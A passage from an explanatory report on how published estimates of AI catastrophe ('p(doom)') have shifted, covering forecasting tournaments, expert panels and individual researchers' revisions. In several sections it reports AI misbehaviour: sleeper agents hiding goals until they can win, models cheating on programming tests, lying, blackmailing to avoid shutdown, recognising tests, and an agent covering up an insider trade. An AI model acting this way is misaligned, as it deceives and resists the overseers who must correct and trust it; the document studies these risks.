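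It is hard to tell whether any of these estimates was a revision. In 2019 Christiano had estimated that a failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. His 22% chance of takeover implies a similar loss, 11%, if a takeover would destroy half of that value on average, but about double his earlier estimate if it would destroy nearly all of it. The 46% was the first detailed public statement of a broader worry, much of which was unrelated to AI takeover.

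In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the statement, which gives no percentage. The statement is not evidence that he became more worried, because it assumes that alignment does not improve, whereas his 22% estimate allowed for people doing their best. In 2023 he had already put eventual takeover at 80–90% if nobody ever tried to prevent it, though that condition differs from the one in the 2026 statement.

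### Alexander's fall from 33% to 20%

On 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 33%. He went "back and forth more than I can really justify", but thought humanity would more likely than not survive. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gives his reasons. An AI able to kill everyone while people tried to stop it would have to be far smarter than any human genius. Before it arrived, people would have many weaker systems that were as clever as great scientists and would mostly cooperate. Millions of these systems could work on alignment or prepare defences.

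Pessimists reply that some of those helpers might be sleeper agents that hide their goals and behave well until they can win. They could hand over a convincing but false solution to alignment. The risk therefore depends largely on how early AI systems begin to pursue a single goal consistently. Alexander expected this to happen gradually, which would give people time to use the helpers first.

In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems that humans could not stop will want to eliminate humanity, given the effort that companies now put into safety. With only ordinary corporate incentives, he would say 50%. He wrote the post after *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped write, came out in April 2025. He was encouraged that language models seemed "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting", and still expected human-level AI researchers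 to help solve alignment in time.

This looks like a real fall, since both figures mainly concern humanity being killed, though the second assumes that AI reaches the point of no return. Its date is unclear, because Alexander says he had already settled on 20% before he thought that an international pause in AI development was realistic. The 20% also leaves out much of what counts as existential catastrophe. If AI does not eliminate humanity, he gives a further 30% chance that it permanently limits humanity's potential, for example through a lasting dictatorship. His total is therefore 44%:

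20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%.

Alexander also admits that he may not be adjusting his estimate properly for new considerations. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If that removed the danger, his 20% should drop to 12%. He stays at 20% because a pause may only delay the disaster, and because pauses are more likely in worlds where things would have gone well anyway. He concedes that he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

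### Hendrycks's reported rise

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, reported the largest upward change on record from 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him as saying that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His odds of catastrophe rose about sixteenfold, from 1:4 to at least 4:1, which would have required very strong evidence or a new view of the whole problem.

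The quotation includes no reason for the change, no definition of doom and no deadline. The 20% is Hendrycks's recollection in 2023, not a forecast that anyone could check at the time. He presumably knows roughly what he used to think, so the change belongs among the revisions, but with less confidence than Shah's move from 5% to 9%, where both figures and the reason were written down in the same discussion. The two years run from after GPT-3 to about the release of GPT-4, so language models are a plausible but unestablished cause.

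### The extinction statement and the lists

In his March post, Alexander listed others' estimates, which ranged from 2% to over 90%, and had trouble thinking of other famous pessimists who had published a number. High estimates already existed, but few came from people the public knew.

On 30 May 2023, Hendrycks's centre published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the organisers kept it to 22 words because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the danger would look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks said the organisers had not wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions.

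The statement includes no probability. Bengio could have signed it with an estimate of 1%, since he considers even that risk unacceptable, and Hendrycks signed it with an estimate of over 80%. But it probably made it easier for people to state their estimates. Bensinger had argued in 2021 that people kept high estimates to themselves for fear of sounding like cranks, and after May 2023 they could point to Turing Award winners who took the risk of extinction seriously.

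Journalists and podcast hosts also began asking for figures. That July, Fast Company told readers how to calculate their own p(doom), and in December The New York Times called it a grim new metric. Some published figures may have involved little thought. When an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the chance that she would die from AI before 2100, she said about 20% "off the top of my head". Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, simply agreed with an interviewer's suggested range of 10% to 90%. The book's web page lists both answers as expert estimates.

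Public lists then put such answers side by side. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that shows individuals' estimates next to the median from a survey of machine learning researchers and the mean from Bensinger's survey of 44 safety researchers. PauseAI warns that definitions differ and that many entries have no time horizon. According to the list's notes, Vitalik Buterin's number is for takeover only, and Hinton's is for extinction within 30 years "if unregulated", a condition most articles omit.

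Lists can also make it look as though someone has revised an estimate. Alexander's list gave the computer scientist Scott Aaronson 2%. That figure seems to come from a post in which Aaronson named 2% as the highest risk he might accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions, which is not a forecast. In October 2026 Aaronson gave a range of 5–50%, which looks like a steep rise when placed beside the 2%.

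Another version of the PauseAI list adds the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who put doom at 70% in 2023, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put it above 99%. The number of very high entries therefore rose by two without anyone raising an estimate. Published estimates across a whole field can change in the same way. If 10 of 100 researchers privately believe that doom is more likely than not, and one researcher in ten publishes a figure, readers will see about one such estimate. If half of the researchers publish, readers will see about five, although no one's belief has changed. In Grace's survey, which questioned researchers regardless of whether they wanted publicity, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and 2023.

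Public attention surged again in September 2026, when a post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the danger of AI, drew over 110 million views on X. Axios described an online panic as the public learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction. One of Coxon's Anthropic colleagues had added to the alarm with a new estimate, but the other figures Axios cited, including Hinton's 10–20%, had been public for at least a year.

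## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels, 2022 to 2026

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, asked superforecasters and experts for the probability of precisely described disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants debated their estimates with one another, but neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters persuaded the other group, and the AI experts' estimates were several times the superforecasters'. Most of the estimates that made news after ChatGPT came from interviews, and few specified an exact outcome or deadline.

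### The 2022 figures

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the organisers, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
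| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Only 30 AI experts answered the first question, compared with 88 superforecasters, so the experts' 12% estimate comes from a small sample. The experts' estimates for 2100 are five to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Their estimates for 2030 are 35 times as high for catastrophe and 200 times as high for extinction.

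Forecasters with low estimates gave largely practical reasons. They argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that humans would defend themselves. Some also doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Forecasters with high estimates answered that an AI would need to succeed only once and might have many means, from engineered viruses to attacks on supply chains. They also expected people to hand critical systems over to AI because it would run them more efficiently. The two groups also disagreed widely about the chance that AI would kill one person in ten, and the argument about remote places is hardly a reason to doubt that outcome, though it is a reason to doubt extinction.

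Doubts about AGI explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the two groups were closer over the longer period.

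Forecasters who gave low estimates could still consider the danger important. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI one.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 2%. A participant who believes 20% but predicts that superforecasters will say 2% scores better on that prediction than one who believes 2% and predicts 10%. The method rewards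 knowledge of other people's opinions, in the hope that those who understand opinions well also judge the world well. The organisers also gave prizes for good written rationales.

The best scorers were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, the median probability was 3% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than judgement.

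### Why few people moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Several participants offered explanations in the comments. Teams had argued in written threads, and one participant described the teams as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. That participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another had wanted to set up calls, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

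Alexander thought many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and could not absorb them while working on so many other questions. One participant, by contrast, had spent so much time on a forum where people worry about AI that he had nearly forgotten intelligent people could see recent AI progress as hype, and he was not ready to argue with them.

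Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may have been about how fragile the world is rather than about AI. If so, arguments about AI alone would do little to bring their estimates closer.

The 12% estimate is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought in 2022. According to a commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter guessed that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including high estimates of risk. About 42% of the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who often regard AI as a leading danger.

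### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to test whether people would converge given more time and better opponents. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose both groups for their views, neither group's median represents a wider population.

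The sceptics read essays on the case for taking AI risk seriously and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined more narrowly than Ord did. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or yearly world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Permanent rule by AI over a large and prosperous humanity would not count. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought this focus might be misleading. The commenter otherwise held views similar to the concerned group's,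 but thought extinction accounted for perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The starting medians match the 0.1% and 25% that Lohn quotes. By the end, six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another now gave more weight to an AI takeover that would not meet the study's definition of an existential catastrophe, which reflects a change in the kind of disaster expected more than a decrease in worry. The sixth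 gave no reason.

One participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because of a change in public awareness that had culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was presumably the extinction statement of 30 May, published the day before the project ended. That revision accounts for about 2.7 points of the 4.6-point fall in the group's mean. The publicity that made high estimates easier to state in 2023 thus made some people who already held them less pessimistic, because they now expected society to do more about the danger.

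Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth sceptic's estimate rose only because the first forecast contained a typing error. The group's median rose by 0.02 percentage points while its mean fell, so these changes do not show that the sceptics had grown more worried.

The two medians ended five percentage points closer together, but the arguments explain little of this change, since half of the concerned participants who changed their estimates were reacting to events outside the project. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining disagreement.

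### What might change their minds

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take such a finding seriously, while the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one. Yet in expectation the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

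Simple arithmetic helps explain why a single finding can't be expected to do much. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would bring the estimate down to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%:

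0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The reassuring event would change this person's mind a lot, but they think it is unlikely. The result they expect would change their estimate by less than five points.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would assume their peers had seen surprising new evidence, though conformity may explain some of it. Either way, if ten people in such a group raise their estimates, the ten revisions may have only one or two independent causes.

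Over much longer periods, the groups largely agreed. Each group's median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

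The groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics still gave a median of 1% and the concerned group 32%. This suggests that they did not disagree mainly about how hard it would be to kill the last few survivors.

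### The 2025 check

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
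| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters, whose median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035. The experts' median was 2030.

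On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

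The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the experts' better record on AI benchmarks nor the superforecasters' general reputation therefore proves whether the experts' 12% or the superforecasters' 2.13% is closer to the truth. The result also undermines the evidence from reciprocal scoring. People who were good at predicting their colleagues' answers gave lower risk estimates, but people who were good at predicting events did not.

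This test was not very sensitive. The questions covered only two or three years, many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a person can judge hydrogen prices well without being able to judge whether an AI would turn on its developers. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

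### The expert panel in 2026

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, runs monthly surveys instead of one long debate. Its experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined by the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimates under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates without assuming either scenario.

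| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, no assumption about progress | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 panel, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the rapid figures as roughly five times the slow ones, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

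### Comparing the experts of 2022 and 2026

The experts' 12% estimate from 2022 is best compared with their 5% estimate from 2026, because neither assumes a particular speed of AI progress. Using the 2026 estimate for rapid progress, 10%, would understate the decline, and using the one for slow progress, 2%, would overstate it.

The experts' estimate for 2100 was less than half as high in 2026 as it had been under four years earlier, while AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but the two estimates came from different people. The 2022 figure comes from 30 AI specialists who stayed to the end of a demanding project on existential risk, whereas the 2026 panel includes a broader set of professions. Panel members also answer new questions every month and presumably spend much less time on each. The 2026 question covers catastrophes that AI "directly" causes, which may exclude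 some that the earlier experts had counted, such as a war that AI helped to start.

Estimates for catastrophe from all causes suggest that the change of respondents affected the results. The median expert across all fields put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% in 2022, while the panel's experts put it at 10% in 2026. If experts had become less worried only about AI, their estimates for everything else should have stayed about the same. Subtracting the AI medians from the totals leaves about 8% in 2022 and 5% in 2026. The calculation is crude, because medians do not strictly add up and the 2022 AI median of 12% came from AI experts alone, but the drop is what one would expect if the newer panel were less pessimistic in general.

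The near-term estimates did not fall in the same way. The 2022 estimate was 0.35% over about eight years and the 2026 estimate was 0.3% over about four and a half, so the implied risk per year rose by roughly half. With probabilities this small, a few people rounding differently could produce such a change.

The safest conclusion is that a broad panel in 2026 was less worried about the rest of the century than a small, self-selected group had been in 2022. No published comparison tracks the same experts across both studies, so individual experts may have become more or less worried. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that expert estimates in general rose steeply with each new generation of AI systems.

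The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models, after one matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In September, the median probability of an AI catastrophe across four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is almost identical to the AI experts' 12% from 2022. But the models were probably trained on text that discusses the tournament and other published estimates, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

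### Superforecasters since 2022

It is unclear whether superforecasters have raised their estimates of catastrophe. They answered the panel's questions in 2026 too, but the institute's two articles on the results give only the experts' medians for the 10% threshold. The adversarial collaboration comes closest to a repeated measurement. Its sceptics, most of them superforecasters, hardly changed their estimates in the two months after GPT-4 came out.

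Superforecasters are more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, they gave a median probability of 70% that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Fifty deaths would satisfy this question, whereas a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would kill at least 800 million people.

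Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares recent predictions with what happened and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Todd, a member of the panel, forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters, however, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

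Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. A single surprise would prove little, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have erred in the same direction every year.

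Between 2025 and 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but a larger effect would not necessarily cause more deaths. Their answers after the tournament give some idea of how much their extinction estimates might change in response to faster progress alone. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, but only to 1%, half the AI experts' estimate without that assumption.

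## Lower estimates after language models proved steerable

The progress of language models led some researchers to lower their estimates of catastrophe. Their reason is that these models understand what people want and mostly do it, which older accounts of the danger had not led them to expect. The clearest case is David Dalrymple, then a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Few other people have published both an old and a new figure. Several became more hopeful without giving a number, and others were never very worried.

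### From game-players to language models

AlphaGo and the other game-playing systems of the 2010s learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, without any information about human values. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell were still debating whether AI could ever understand those values.

The argument for a lower estimate has five steps:

1. The older scenarios assumed an agent that becomes a brilliant strategist without learning what people care about. Its goals would be whatever its training happened to reward, and people would probably be in the way.
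2. Developers build language models differently. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and a model that predicts what people write about a broken promise has to pick up a good deal about how people see promises.
3. People then rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to give more of the kind that people prefer. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.
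4. The resulting models usually do what their developers intend. This is more likely if alignment is fairly easy than if the older scenarios are right, so it counts against those scenarios.
5. Companies release many models, each only somewhat more capable than the last. They can find faults in one and correct them in the next, whereas Yudkowsky's case for doom assumed that the first serious failure would be the last.

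The fourth step is the most disputed. A model can know what people value without acting on it, which is partly why Ord's verdict on language models was mixed. Some older scenarios also included human feedback from the start. *Without specific countermeasures*, published a few months before ChatGPT, describes a scenario in which AI companies work hard to make their models safe in day-to-day use but are not especially alert to a takeover, which then happens. Models behave well in daily use in this scenario, so such behaviour is not evidence against it.

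*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a more general version of the same worry. Training might produce a mix of strange, non-human drives that happen to lead to highly rated behaviour. The same drives could lead to disaster in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar situation.

### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, set out an influential version of the optimistic case in *AI pause will likely backfire* in September 2023. Her argument rests on comparing AI training with raising children. Parents cannot see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and even these crude tools work on most children. But developers can read and change every weight in a neural network. They choose a measure of good behaviour, calculate how each weight affects it, adjust the weights slightly to improve it, and repeat.

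Belrose argued that this procedure, called gradient descent, is almost impossible to trick. A secret plan to kill the developers would use circuitry that does nothing to earn better ratings, and training favours the simplest network that performs well, so it should tend to remove that circuitry. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it already was. Users could still manipulate it into saying harmful things, but people can manipulate even the best humans. Belrose thought nearly all the remaining risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in ability, which would leave no time to notice and fix a fault.

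In late November 2023 Belrose and the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both the figure and their description of it as "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk".

The 1% may not mean that Pope had lowered his own estimate. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) had argued that human values are not very complex and that deep learning can instil them, and Pope guessed a 5% chance of doom at the time. But the 1% was a joint figure, and "doom" may have covered more than extinction.

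Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. He agreed that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of research into models' inner workings undermined that hope.

Byrnes thought that even an easy technical solution would leave a serious danger, because not everyone would use it. He expected somebody to build an AI that badly wants something to happen in the world, perhaps to make money, to win a war or just to see what it would do. He therefore expected both well-supervised AI systems and uncontrolled ones that seek power, and leaned towards thinking humanity would lose. He called this very uncertain, but did not see how anyone could think carefully about the chance of an AI takeover ever happening and put it as low as 1%. Takeover is a broader outcome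 than extinction, so some of the difference between Byrnes's view and the essay's comes from how each defined the outcome.

His other main objection was that Belrose and Pope had drawn their evidence from language models, while he expected the most powerful AI to learn more like a brain, changing its own connections as it thinks. A person can lie in bed and work out something important without any new information, so controlling what such an AI sees gives limited control over what it thinks. Developers also couldn't repeat an experiment on it exactly, because it would have changed in the meantime. And people can hold a secret desire for years, through millions of other thoughts, without their brains erasing it. Belrose denied that the pair's argument depended on language models and said it should hold for almost any AI whose internals developers can directly optimise.

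If Byrnes is right about the design of future AI, years of good behavior by language models would give him almost no reason to lower his estimate. He found many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible on the assumption that dangerous AI would develop from language models, but he said the same of the pessimistic ones.

Other critics suspected that human feedback only makes a model play a nicer character. Belrose answered that internalising a goal just means continuing to pursue it in new situations, and that researchers can study how well neural networks do this.

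### The return of trial and error

Reasoning models were a harder test of that question. Companies trained o1 and its successors with much more reinforcement learning, often rewarding a model for solving a problem rather than for pleasing a human rater. This was closer to how AlphaGo learned, though the models had first learned from text.

*Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 by Jan Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, lists the bad early results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 often lied. Most models of this generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In early 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about these problems. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, also describes deception as increasingly visible that year, along with "emergent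 misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing bad code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways.

Alexander finds some comfort in emergent misalignment, in which a little training towards bad behaviour makes a model bad in many other ways. He takes this as a sign that models represent "good" and "evil" as packages, so a little training towards good behaviour might bring the rest of human goodness too. He still counts the cheating as a reason for pessimism. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he expects powerful AI to have had both training that makes it ambitious and training that makes it good, and he hopes the result will resemble a workaholic who would never commit murder for an extra dollar.

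By January 2026 Leike thought his memo had aged badly. His main evidence came from automated auditing. In these tests, one AI model puts a second in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown it could prevent by harming people, and a third judges how the second behaves. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better than those from May. Blackmail and similar behaviour had fallen to essentially zero after some fairly simple extra training. OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved.

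A model might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. It removed that data, and the final model recognised tests less often and behaved better. Leike concluded that test recognition explained only a small part of the progress, though he could not vouch for other companies' models. He was assessing his own employer's models, and he calls auditing very imperfect.

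Adrià Garriga-Alonso, then an AI safety researcher, had gone further in November 2025 in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which discusses an experiment where an AI trading agent, under pressure from its managers, makes an illegal insider trade and covers it up. The agent almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and did it nearly 100% of the time when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso took this to mean that the model was trying to guess what its managers wanted. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

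Garriga-Alonso also answered the objection that current models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He argued that models that weak should also be too weak to hide a plot in the reasoning they write out before answering, yet nobody had caught one planning to take over the world. This is a good argument as long as the written reasoning stays readable and honest, but it would not apply to a future system that does most of its thinking in a form nobody can read. He described himself as "fairly convinced" and gave no probability. In December he left his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

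### Who lowered a published figure

Dalrymple bases his revision on the behaviour of language models. In *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he says that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models seem to have grasped what it means to be good, and no longer merely mirror human values. He had earlier concluded from systems like AlphaZero that an AI could have strategic ability without moral ability. He still believes this is possible, but he now thinks the most efficient way for an AI to become a good strategist involves learning nearly every human concept, including moral ones, and making them more coherent.

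His estimate of 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment. The title of a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, gives his figure as 5%. That is the bottom of the January range, so it may not be a further drop.

Dalrymple's revision from 45% to 6.5% is larger than it looks in percentage points, because the odds fell roughly twelvefold, from about 0.82 to 0.07. A change of that size makes sense if what he observed was twelve times as likely in a world where AI turns out safe as in one where it causes extinction. If a dangerous AI would behave this well at this stage 80% as often as a safe one, the same observations should lower an estimate of 45% only to about 40%. Critics thought his evidence could not distinguish a safe AI from a dangerous one, because much of it seemed to come from long conversations with the models, and a model could be skilled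 at seeming good.

The optimists Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers vague theoretical arguments and parables instead of evidence. If a theory predicts that dangerous AI will behave well until it can win, good behaviour before then cannot refute it. The theory could still be true, but its supporters need some other reason for confidence.

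The other documented falls are smaller or owe less to the models' behaviour:

| Who | Earlier figure | Later figure | Part played by well-behaved language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 40–50%, extinction | 5–8%, January 2026 | Main reason |
| Alexander | 33%, March 2023 | 20%, by 2026 | A reason for optimism, but he does not explain the fall |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for one route to catastrophe | 5–10%, early 2024 | 1–5%, November 2025 | Main reason |
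| A forum writer | 5% | 1%, about 2025 | Listed as having an uncertain effect |

The forum writer's post, *My AI vibes are shifting*, written in about half an hour, gives mainly social and economic reasons for the lower figure: AGI seemed further off, more companies were sharing the revenue, and the public was coming to dislike AI. One commenter did not see how these reasons justified a fall from 5% to 1%.

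The concerned forecasters who went from 25% to 20% in 2023 do not belong in the table, because those who gave reasons mostly cited the public and political response to AI. Bengio expressed optimism in early 2026 but gave no new number. Neither did Leike, although he said he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. In 2023 he had accepted a range of 10–90%, which was so wide that he could have become far less worried without leaving it.

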